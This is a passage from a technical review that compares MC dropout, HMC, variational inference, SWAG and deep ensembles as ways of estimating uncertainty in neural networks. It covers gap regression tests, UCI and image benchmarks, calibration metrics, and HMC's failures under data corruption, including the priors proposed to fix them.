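Exact inference cut the error to about a third. With one hidden layer, choosing examples at random worked much better than using either approximation, and with four layers the approximations' choices made almost no difference. Mean-field VI did not sample clusters near the centre of the data, as the theorem would suggest. Dropout failed because it did not become more certain about clusters it had already sampled heavily, an example of Osband's objection on real data.

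Farquhar and colleagues accept the theorems for one hidden layer but reply that nobody has proved the problem for deeper networks. In their HMC experiments on small networks, ignoring correlations did less harm as depth increased. In deep image classifiers, they found no significant difference between SWAG with correlations and SWAG without them. Neither finding shows that training recovers the posterior. Both versions of SWAG use a Gaussian with a single peak, and both can miss the same features of the posterior. The disagreement also has much to do with the tests each group used. Foong and colleagues looked at error bars in regression with few inputs, where gaps in the data are easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues relied largely on performance in image classification, where it is hard to say what lies between two photographs. Their argument about depth concerns mean-field VI, so it gives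 dropout little support beyond the existence result.

### A flat band across the gap

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a similar test on networks with two hidden layers, where dropout's uncertainty could in principle widen in a gap. They took training points from a wavy curve, with inputs between $-1.3$ and $1.3$ but none between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The dropout network had 32 units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled using the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of HMC that sets path lengths automatically.

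With 15, 50 and 150 training points, the uncertainty bands of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow around the data and widened in the gap and beyond its outer edges. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere. In a test with two inputs and a hole in the data, dropout's variance was again no larger inside the hole than elsewhere, even though its predictions there were badly wrong.

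The comparison is flawed because the sampled network used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU. *Deep Insights* notes that the shape of the uncertainty depends heavily on the type of unit, so the two networks might have differed even with perfect inference. This probably does not explain the flat band in the gap, since Foong and colleagues used ReLU units throughout and found the same contrast between dropout and HMC. The sampled network is also a slightly odd reference, because its band around the data hardly changed when the noise standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.2, although noisier data should widen the posterior. Dropout's variance did increase with the noise, contrary to the analysis of linear networks.

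Training the dropout network several times from different random starts and combining the predictions partly fixed the problem. The runs agreed near the data but disagreed in the gap, so the combined uncertainty band was wider there. The band's shape was even closer to the Bayesian references when Djupskås and colleagues switched dropout off, leaving an ordinary deep ensemble. The useful variation therefore came from the random starts, while the masks mostly added a constant width. This fix also loses MC dropout's main advantage, which is that it requires training only one network.

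The fits were poor and unstable. Over 100 random starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.16, on data scaled to have variance 1. Some of the trouble may therefore come from using a small network with a fairly strong dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

### Measured distance from HMC

A single number for how far each method is from the posterior would be more useful. It can come from comparing predictions, but not from a divergence between weight distributions, which is infinite for dropout, as in the ten-weight regression of Le Folgoc and colleagues.

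Izmailov and colleagues used two such measures for their CIFAR-10 run. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation also takes the probabilities into account:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|\,p_{\text{HMC}}(c \mid x_i) - p_{\text{method}}(c \mid x_i)\,\big|$$

For example, if HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another method gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the two methods agree on the top class and the total variation between their predictions is 0.2. Total variation ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that put all their probability on different classes.

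Deep ensembles were about as close to HMC as SGLD was, and both were closer than mean-field VI. The comparison did not include MC dropout. The small regression tests suggest that it would do no better than mean-field VI, since the two failed in similar ways wherever Foong and colleagues compared them. But errors in the width of the distribution may hardly affect a classifier's probabilities on most test images, where one class wins by a wide margin. A method could therefore have high agreement with HMC on test images while its uncertainty was badly wrong in a gap in the training data.

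Any such measurement also depends on giving both methods the same sensible prior. Foong and colleagues calculate that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, a standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives the outputs a prior standard deviation of about 1,000. They divided the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the outputs at a reasonable scale.

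## Accuracy and calibration on data like the training data

On inputs that resemble the training set, MC dropout does better than expected from its weak theoretical basis. It has beaten Gaussian variational inference in several direct comparisons, including the largest recent one. Stochastic-gradient samplers run for long enough are about one percentage point more accurate than MC dropout on photographs. Researchers have rarely compared it with HMC, and the most thorough comparison used only 104 test images.

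### Dropout against variational inference

Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, looked for a classifier for 4MOST, a telescope survey that will record up to 40 million spectra in five years. A spectrum gives an object's brightness at thousands of wavelengths, and the classifier has to identify the type of star or galaxy from it. The team used 260,000 observed spectra in 13 classes and about 200,000 simulated ones in ten, and kept 15% of each set for testing. The observed test set has about 39,000 spectra, so an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

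All the models used the same small convolutional architecture, with about 122,000 weights. The dropout version masked units in every convolutional block at a rate of 12.5% and averaged its predictions over 100 passes.

| Method | Accuracy, observed | NLL, observed | Accuracy, simulated | NLL, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.5% | not reported | 92.8% | not reported |
| MC dropout | 92.6% | 0.210 | 93.9% | 0.142 |
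| Mean-field VI | 91.4% | 0.230 | 91.7% | 0.192 |

Dropout also had the better Brier score on both datasets. Letting the variational Gaussian model some correlations between weights did not help.

The comparison somewhat favours dropout. Barton and colleagues switched off batch normalisation only for VI, because the two worked badly together, so VI used a different network. They chose the dropout rate and weight decay by grid search, but tried only one fixed width and a learned width for the prior. VI was about two points more accurate with the fixed width, which shows that it was sensitive to the prior. Another width might have done better still, and they also suspect that the prior hurt VI's results.

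Monte Carlo dropout's lead over the ordinary network may come from training with dropout rather than from averaging predictions over different masks. The ordinary network was trained without dropout, and on the simulated spectra it began to overfit after about 30 epochs. The study did not test a network trained with dropout and run once without masks, which would have separated the two effects.

Barton and colleagues report an ECE of 1.80% for dropout, 2.21% for VI and 1.78% for the ordinary network on the observed spectra, and conclude that no method was better calibrated than the ordinary network. However, they compute ECE in the limit of infinitely many bins, where each prediction has its own bin. A prediction made with 80% confidence then has a gap of 0.2 if it is right and 0.8 if it is wrong, so a perfectly calibrated model would average 0.32 on such predictions instead of zero. This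 version of ECE is lower when a model gives confident correct answers, and is a poor measure of calibration. NLL and the Brier score are more reliable evidence, and dropout scores better than VI on both.

*Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) found the same order in a regression problem. A turbulence closure is a formula that approximates the effect of swirls too small to simulate. A network with only 963 weights learned three coefficients of such a formula from two inputs, using 80,000 noise-free training points. The root mean squared errors on 490,000 test points, in units of 0.0001, were 4.3 for an ensemble of 40 networks, 12.4 for MC dropout and 33.5 for VI. A single ordinary network scored 6.8, so MC dropout and VI both made the predictions worse.

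VI was at a disadvantage here as well, because its likelihood assumed a noise variance of 0.1, on outputs scaled to have variance 1, although the data contained no noise. A loose fit to the curve was therefore penalized only weakly. VI's error bars were also too narrow in places, with the true value nearly two standard deviations from the prediction.

Dropout's spread, by contrast, was much larger than its actual errors. This fits the earlier finding that the spread at a fixed dropout rate does not shrink as data accumulate, since a small network trained on 80,000 noise-free points should have hardly any epistemic uncertainty. The stated dropout rate was 0.1%. With about 40 hidden units, roughly 96% of the passes would then drop nothing, and the whole spread would come from the other 4%. Grogan and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in larger networks.

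### Training time and the UCI regression tests

The best-known scores for dropout come from ten small regression datasets in a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The tasks include predicting house prices in Boston, the strength of concrete and the drag on yachts. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with an early form of VI and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which gives each weight a Gaussian and updates it one training example at a time. Dropout had the highest log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its error was the lowest or tied for lowest on all but the yacht data.

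Some of these leads are tiny. On the Boston data, dropout had an error of 2.97 and PBP had 3.01, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. Gal and Ghahramani also ran their network on that dataset with the dropout rate set to zero, and got an error of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59. These results were about the same as PBP's and far better than VI's (4.32 and −2.90). Most of the advantage over VI therefore came from ordinary training, and dropout added a smaller improvement.

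Training time mattered even more. Gal and Ghahramani trained dropout for about 400 epochs to match PBP's running time, and it had not converged by then. Later papers trained their own methods to convergence but copied these early dropout scores as the baseline. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) reran dropout for 4,000 epochs on all but the largest dataset and chose the dropout rate and noise level on held-out data. The table gives log-likelihoods, where higher is better. VMG and PBP-MV are newer methods that model correlations between the weights of a layer.

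| Dataset | VI | PBP | Dropout, short training | Dropout, long and tuned | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.46 | −2.54 |
| Concrete strength | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 | −2.93 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Energy efficiency | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.21 | −1.06 | −1.01 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Naval propulsion | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.80 | 4.45 | 2.46 | 4.85 |
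| Power plant | −2.89 | −2.84 | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Protein structure | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.84 | −2.77 |
| Red wine quality | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| Yacht drag | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 | −1.25 | −1.30 | −1.64 |

Dropout beat VMG on three of the nine datasets with short training and on seven with long training and tuning. Even then, it lost to PBP-MV on five. Mukhoti and colleagues say that where dropout was not the best, it came second only to PBP-MV. That is too generous to dropout, because VMG beat it on the energy and protein data, another variational method beat it on the naval data, and a version of stochastic-gradient HMC beat it on the yacht data. Mukhoti and colleagues also took the other methods' scores from the original papers, so the tuning budgets may still have differed. They are still right on their main point, that several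 papers had claimed to beat a baseline that had not finished training.

These log-likelihoods say less about uncertainty than they seem to. Suppose a model gives every input the same Gaussian error bar, with a standard deviation equal to its test error $r$. Its average log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \log r$$

Tuned dropout had an error of 4.82 on the concrete data. With that error, a constant error bar would have scored −2.99, compared with dropout's −2.93. On the power plant and protein data, the constant error bar would have scored −2.81 and −2.87, almost exactly the same as dropout. On the energy and yacht data, it would have clearly beaten dropout, with −0.80 and −1.02. PBP-MV's scores are also mostly close to those of the constant error bar. The comparison slightly favors the constant error bar because its width comes from the test set. But the ranking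 on these datasets still mainly reflects how accurate the predictions are and whether the overall noise level is right, and it hardly tests whether a method can identify its less reliable predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on five of the same datasets, and it usually matched or beat SWAG, SGLD and a form of VI in both error and log-likelihood. On the Boston data, SWAG had a slightly lower error than HMC but a clearly worse log-likelihood. They did not test dropout. Their scores are not comparable with those in the table because their network predicted a separate noise level for each input.

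### Samplers on familiar photographs

The large HMC run on CIFAR-10 shows how much a better approximation to the posterior can improve results on images like the training data. The table also shows how often each method predicts the same top class as HMC. For HMC itself, the value compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% |
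| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% |

HMC also had the best log-likelihood, here and on the IMDB film reviews. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Bayesian neural networks have consistently trailed deep ensembles in benchmarks, and cite Fort and colleagues' (2020) explanation that the usual variational methods cover only one peak of the posterior. The HMC results support that explanation, since the ensemble beat VI but lost to HMC, which is not limited to one peak. The six-point lead over the ordinary network is probably larger than a practitioner would see, because Izmailov and colleagues trained every method without data augmentation, which ordinary networks usually rely on.

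The ordinary network had the worst ECE and was very overconfident. The other methods had similar, low ECEs and were slightly underconfident. Deep ensembles and VI were the best calibrated, even though VI was the furthest from HMC of these averaging methods. A closer match to the posterior therefore improved accuracy but not ECE.

Izmailov and colleagues omitted MC dropout from this comparison too. *URSABench* (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes it in a benchmark with stochastic-gradient samplers, SWAG and ordinary training. The CIFAR columns below show averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and over two architectures. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs.

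| Method | CIFAR accuracy | CIFAR NLL | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.1% | 0.625 | 76.0% | 0.962 |
| MC dropout | 87.2% | 0.554 | 76.0% | 0.951 |
| SGLD | 86.3% | 0.620 | 76.8% | 0.927 |
| Cyclical SGLD, long run | 88.1% | 0.453 | 77.1% | 0.915 |
| SWAG, without correlations | 82.4% | 0.735 | 73.3% | 1.056 |

The long cyclical run had the best accuracy on CIFAR, but it trained there for about nine times as long as dropout. On MNIST, Vadera and colleagues also had enough compute to run HMC. MNIST is so easy that averaging can improve little, and every method was between 98.2% and 98.6% accurate. HMC had the worst NLL there, at 0.059, compared with 0.050 for dropout and 0.045 for the ordinary network.

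Dropout's lead over the ordinary network on CIFAR comes almost entirely from one of the four combinations of network and dataset, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy from 73.2% to 78.6%. With a wide ResNet, it lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.6% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100, and made the NLL worse on both. Vadera and colleagues applied dropout only before the final layer, at a rate of 0.2, so their results don't show how dropout throughout the network would perform. They also fine-tuned from the ordinary network, which doubled the total training time. Dropout on a single layer seems unlikely to add five points, so the extra training may explain much of the ResNet-50's gain.

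They also used AUROC to measure how well each method's uncertainty separates its mistakes from its correct answers. On the CIFAR sets, dropout scored 0.914 and the long cyclical SGLD run scored 0.919. On ImageNet, all the averaging methods scored between 0.845 and 0.851. A user who only wants a person to review familiar images when the model is uncertain would notice little difference between the methods.

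### Radio galaxies

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) compares dropout, HMC, VI, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a deep ensemble on the same tests. The task was to classify radio images of galaxies by whether their jets are brightest near the centre or at their outer ends. Experts had labelled the images with confidence, but there were only 584 for training, 145 for validation and 104 for testing. The network had 232,444 weights.

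They ran two HMC chains, which took 170 hours on two GPUs, and kept 200 samples. Each simulated path was about one-thirtieth as long as the rule of Izmailov and colleagues recommends for their prior. But they kept only every thousandth sample, and a thousand short moves in random directions cover about the same distance as one path of the recommended length. Training VI took 40 minutes on one GPU. The dropout network dropped half the units before each of its last two fully connected layers.

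For calibration they report an uncertainty calibration error (UCE). They do not print a formula but cite Laves and colleagues (2019), whose measure is ECE with confidence replaced by entropy:

$$\text{UCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{err}(B_m) - \text{unc}(B_m)\,\big|$$

The bins $B_m$ now group predictions by uncertainty, $\text{err}$ is the share of wrong answers in a bin, and $\text{unc}$ is the average entropy divided by its largest possible value. The scores below appear to be percentages, and lower is better in both columns.

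| Method | Test error | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.2% | 14.8 |
| HMC, no augmentation | 6.2% | 12.7 |
| VI | 3.9% | 12.8 |
| Laplace, last layer | 8.9% | 23.8 |
| MC dropout | 7.9% | 25.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 7.7% | 24.4 |
| Best ordinary network | 5.8% | not reported |

Dropout made about twice as many errors as HMC and VI, and its UCE was the highest in the study. However, the test set had only 104 images, so each image changes the error rate by about one percentage point, and the gap in error amounts to four galaxies. If a classifier's true error rate is 8%, its measured error rate on 104 random images has a standard error of 2.7 points. Mohan and Scaife ran every method except HMC ten times, but always tested on the same 104 images, so the repeats did not reduce this sampling error. Dropout's results also varied by 2.8 points between runs, compared with 0.01 for VI.

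The gap in UCE does not establish that dropout's confidence was further from its accuracy than VI's, because a less accurate model can have a higher UCE even when it is perfectly calibrated. With two classes, a classifier that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time has an error rate of 5% and a normalised entropy of 29%, so its UCE is 24. One that is always 98% confident and right 98% of the time has a UCE of 12. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their UCEs differ by about as much as those of dropout and VI in the table. ECE would have been a more direct test because it compares confidence with accuracy.

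The study also compared one weak form of dropout with a heavily adjusted form of VI. It applied dropout only in the last two layers, which left the convolutional layers fixed, so the spread of predictions could not reflect uncertainty about the image features. VI needed a posterior temperature of 0.01 or below to predict well. In a linear model, a temperature of 0.01 would make the posterior standard deviations ten times smaller, so the winning VI network was probably close to a single setting of the weights. It also trained for 1,500 epochs, while the dropout network trained for at most 600. HMC did not need a lowered temperature, with or without data augmentation.

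Mohan and Scaife went on to test whether the methods noticed unusual inputs. One set contained 117 radio galaxies from a newer telescope, with the same two types but different image properties. The other contained 104 galaxies photographed in visible light, which have neither label. They scored each image by its energy,

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

averaged over the samples of the weights. Large logits give a low energy, so familiar images should have low energies and unfamiliar ones high energies. HMC and VI separated the visible-light galaxies well from the familiar ones, while the scores overlapped considerably for dropout, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation. Only HMC clearly distinguished the radio galaxies from the newer telescope.

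They judged the separation from histograms and reported no AUROC. Some galaxies from the newer telescope had energies as low as −90, which should mark them as extremely familiar. The average energy also ignores disagreement between samples. For example, two samples with logits (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same average energy as two samples that both give (5, 0). The test shows that HMC and VI learned logits of more useful sizes, but it does not measure the spread of predictions that a Bayesian network is supposed to provide.

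Mohan and Scaife recommended VI for future astronomical surveys because it had low error and a modest running time. Dropout performed poorly in their study, which used 584 training images and applied dropout in two layers. Barton and colleagues, also working in astronomy, recommended dropout. It performed best in their study, which used about 180,000 training spectra and applied dropout in every block. The amount of training data and the placement of dropout could both matter, but neither study varied them separately.

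### Dropout rate, weight decay and recalibration

A poor calibration score for dropout often reflects its settings. In a two-class problem, suppose the gap between the logits varies across passes like a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A standard approximation for the averaged probability is

$$\bar{p} \approx \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

With $m = 3$, the averaged probability is 0.95 when $s = 0$, 0.93 when $s = 1$ and 0.87 when $s = 2$. A higher dropout rate increases $s$ and so lowers the confidence. If such predictions are right 90% of the time, the model is overconfident without dropout and underconfident at high dropout rates, and the ECE is lowest at a rate in between.

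Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, which reduces both $m$ and $s$. Halving both, from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.81. Whether this improves calibration again depends on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident to begin with. The weights also adapt to the dropout rate during training, so users have to find good settings by trial. Barton and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy, but the most accurate setting may not be the best calibrated. Among the settings they tried, accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and weight decay had only a slight effect.

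Temperature scaling can correct the confidence afterwards without retraining. Laves and colleagues apply it to dropout by dividing the logits of every pass by the same number $c$ before averaging:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\big(f_m(x)/c\big)$$

The user stores the logits of $M$ passes on a held-out set, finds the $c$ that gives the lowest NLL there, and applies it to new inputs. A value above 1 lowers confidence, and a value below 1 raises it. The temperature $c$ acts on the logits of a trained network, unlike the posterior temperature in the radio galaxy study.

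Temperature scaling can change the class predicted with dropout, although it never does so in a single network, where dividing all the logits by the same number keeps their order. If three passes on a two-class problem give class 1 probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.001, the average is 0.53 and the prediction is class 1. Dividing the logits by $c = 3$ changes these probabilities to 0.61, 0.61 and 0.09, so the average falls to 0.44 and the prediction becomes class 2. Users should therefore check accuracy again after recalibrating.

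Ordinary networks, ensembles and VI can be recalibrated in the same way. The ECE and UCE scores above are from before any recalibration, so recalibrating on a small labelled set could remove part of the difference between the methods.

In regression, tuning the precision $\tau$ has a similar effect, but it changes only the noise term, so it cannot reduce the predictive variance below the variance across passes. Dropout's error bars in the turbulence study were too wide for this tuning to correct. Multiplying all the standard deviations by one factor fitted on held-out data can narrow them. If the actual errors are typically half as large as the stated standard deviations, the factor is about 0.5.

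Rescaling all error bars by a single factor cannot fix ones that are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, acknowledge this limit in their own method, which estimates how the predictions would change if the training examples were weighted differently, then tunes the overall width on validation data. This tuning corrects the overall scale of the uncertainty but not errors in how it varies between directions in weight space. Recalibrating dropout on familiar data would still leave its uncertainty band flat across a gap in the training data.

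## Accuracy and calibration when the data shift

Models usually become less accurate and more overconfident when their inputs change after training. MC dropout often reduces the overconfidence, but it does not reliably improve accuracy, and deep ensembles do better on most tests. HMC is the most accurate method on clean CIFAR-10 photographs but has no accuracy advantage on corrupted ones.

### Corrupted photographs

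In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. They used 16 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted test sets each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they applied dropout before every layer except the first and averaged 128 passes. They tuned every method on clean validation data, except on ImageNet. The table gives medians over the corrupted test sets, and lower is better in every column.

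| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 0.425 | 10.2% | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 0.392 | 7.2% | 0.726 |
| MC dropout | 3.4% | 0.349 | 4.3% | 0.754 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6% | 0.416 | 7.1% | 0.723 |
| Mean-field VI | 6.4% | 0.363 | not run | not run |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 3.7% | 0.299 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

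Temperature scaling works on clean images but fails on badly corrupted ones, because it uses a single temperature fitted to clean data. Suppose a two-class network has a typical logit gap of 4 on clean images, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but is right only 88% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. If a corruption then shrinks the unscaled gap to 3 and the accuracy to 60%, the rescaled confidence is 0.82, which is 22 points too high.

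Dropout was also poorly calibrated under the worst corruptions. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test sets, its ECE was 17.4% or more, compared with 18.0% or more for temperature scaling and 11.0% or more for the ensemble. Doubling the width of the ordinary and dropout networks did not help under medium or strong corruption, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's lead.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, but on ImageNet it did so only on ECE and not on the Brier score, where it did worse than even the ordinary network. The Brier score rewards separating right answers from wrong ones as well as good calibration, so dropout probably made the ImageNet predictions less informative while improving their calibration. Tuning the dropout rate might have avoided this.

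Using dropout only in the last layer barely changed the results on CIFAR-10, probably because, as suggested for the radio galaxy study, every pass uses the same image features.

The ranking of variational inference (VI) depended on the dataset. On MNIST, it had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, where only one layer in each block of the network had random weights, it did worse than dropout. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet.

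They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using 37 million records. To imitate a changing market, they replaced a growing share of the category labels in each record with random ones. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, 8.5% against 10.0% for the ensemble, and its Brier score became better than the ensemble's once more than 60% of the labels were random. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

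### HMC loses its lead

Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC samples on the same 16 corruptions. They expected good results because averaging over many plausible networks should protect against any one network's mistakes.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 |
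| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |

On corrupted images, HMC was only about as accurate as an ordinary network that it had beaten by six points on clean images. SGLD, which approximates the same posterior with a biased sampler, was the most accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that good results under corruption may even indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

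Their first explanation was that a single HMC sample fits the training data less closely than a trained network does, and that averaging samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. They reproduced the effect with a small network on MNIST. Under strong noise, individual HMC samples were about 20% accurate, while the trained network was nearly 60% accurate. Sampling from a very cold posterior, with a temperature of 0.001, removed this difference. This does not explain why noise harms the samples so much more than a trained network.

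### Weights that the training data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the problem to weights that have no effect on any training prediction. Their simplest case is a pixel near the edge of an MNIST image that is black, with value zero, in every training example. A hidden unit in the first layer receives

$$a = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$$

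If pixel $x_k$ is 0 throughout training, every value of the weight $w_k$ gives the same predictions and so the same likelihood. With independent priors on the weights, the posterior for $w_k$ then equals its prior, $p(w_k \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_k)$. Each HMC sample contains a random draw from the prior for this weight, which doesn't affect predictions while the pixel stays black.

Now suppose that noise switches on a hundred such pixels, each with value 1. The prior variance in the CIFAR-10 run was 1/5. With that prior, the pixels add a random amount to the unit's input with variance

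$$100 \times 1^2 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 20,$$

or a standard deviation of about 4.5. Every hidden unit gets its own random amount, which can easily swamp the signal from the digit.

Averaging over samples does not cancel this noise, because each unit applies a ReLU before the average. For example, a unit that receives $-1$ from the rest of the image should output zero, but with the added noise its average output is about 1.3. In a model that is linear in its weights, the noise would cancel in the mean prediction and only the uncertainty would grow.

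An ordinary network trained with weight decay avoids the problem. The training data don't affect $w_k$, so the penalty drives it to zero, and the pixel has no effect on the output whether it is black or not. A deep ensemble averages such networks and is robust for the same reason.

Pixels that are always black are an extreme case, but the same thing happens whenever the training inputs obey an exact linear rule. In the earlier two-weight example, the two inputs were equal, so the difference between the weights kept its prior distribution. The large variance on unfamiliar inputs was correct there, because the training data gave no information about that difference. In a nonlinear network, the variance also distorts the average prediction and can cause the network to misclassify a recognisable image.

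Convolutional networks reuse the same small filter across the whole image, so no weight belongs to one pixel and a black border does not matter by itself. A linear rule matters only if the small patches covered by the filter obey it. Noise breaks such rules, while moving an image sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged. This matches the results, where HMC was weak against noise and much more competitive on shifted, rotated and sheared digits.

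Two further tests support the explanation. Along directions in which MNIST images hardly vary, the first-layer weights in the HMC samples followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while the ordinary network's were near zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation worsened HMC's performance but not the ordinary network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

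Very small training sets should cause the same trouble, because they leave more directions untested. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the ordinary network reached 66.4%. With 1,000, both reached about 90%.

Mean-field VI's inaccuracy partly protects it when the data shift. As in the two-weight example, it leaves too little variance in directions that the data never test, although it can still reproduce the prior for the weights on a pixel that is always black. On MNIST with added noise, a fully connected network was 43.2% accurate with HMC, 62.5% with mean-field VI and 70.6% with ordinary training. All three were about 98% accurate on clean digits.

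### Does dropout escape?

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that MC dropout avoids the problem, but they did not test this claim. Dropout training includes weight decay, so it also drives the weight of an always-black pixel to zero. A dropout mask can only keep or remove that weight, so it stays at zero either way.

For two pixels that are always equal, the argument holds only if the masks apply to hidden units, not inputs. An input mask can drop one pixel and keep the other, so a change in their difference reaches the hidden units in that pass even if it would cancel in the full network.

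*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods with the published HMC samples on CIFAR-10 at the strongest level of corruption. The last column shows the total variation distance between each method's predictions and HMC's.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.9% | 21.7% | 0.39 |
| MC dropout | 62.9% | 14.1% | 0.28 |
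| Mean-field VI | 58.4% | 26.8% | 0.35 |
| SWAG | 69.6% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.3% | 7.5% | 0.31 |
| HMC | 59.2% | 5.5% | 0 |

Dropout was more accurate than HMC but six points less accurate than the ordinary network. Avoiding the dead-pixel problem is evidently not enough to make a method robust. The masks may have reduced this small network's capacity too much, since dropout also lowered the accuracy of some networks on clean photographs in tests by Vadera and colleagues.

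HMC mislabelled about four in ten of the damaged images, but its ECE was low because its confidence had fallen almost as far as its accuracy. The ordinary network was right more often but much more overconfident. It is the better choice here if every damaged image needs a label, but HMC may be preferable if doubtful images can be set aside. The radio galaxy study also supports using HMC to identify doubtful images, since only HMC clearly detected those from a newer telescope.

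Dropout was also closer to HMC than mean-field VI or the deep ensemble was, although the regression tests with gaps in the data had suggested that it would do no better than mean-field VI. However, being close to HMC on these images partly means making the same mistakes. The ensemble was 14 points more accurate than HMC, so it must have disagreed with HMC on at least 14% of the images.

### Priors that ignore untested directions

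The dead-pixel explanation suggests changing the prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one they call EmpCov, for the first layer only:

$$w^{(1)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs (or of their patches in a convolutional network), $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the inputs never vary along some direction, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing there and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. Sampled weights in that direction therefore stay close to zero, much as they would with weight decay.

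With a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, it made HMC competitive with a deep ensemble on many corruptions, but HMC still did worse than a single ordinary network when the corruption changed the contrast. Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem. A cold posterior helped against some kinds of noise but improved the average over all corruptions only slightly.

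The EmpCov prior helped little with fog and added brightness on MNIST, which both raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by $c$, a filter's output changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights. A large negative change pushes the following ReLU units to zero, and the features are lost. A second prior, SumFilter, keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero, and it greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions.

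These priors have a drawback that accuracy on corrupted images does not measure. In the two-weight example, EmpCov with $\epsilon = 0.01$ would cut the variance on the unfamiliar input from 2 to 0.02, about the same as on familiar inputs. The model would no longer respond when an input breaks the rule. This is good if the cause is camera noise but bad if it is a new kind of object, so the designer has to decide in advance which changes the model should ignore.

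### Shifts from the field

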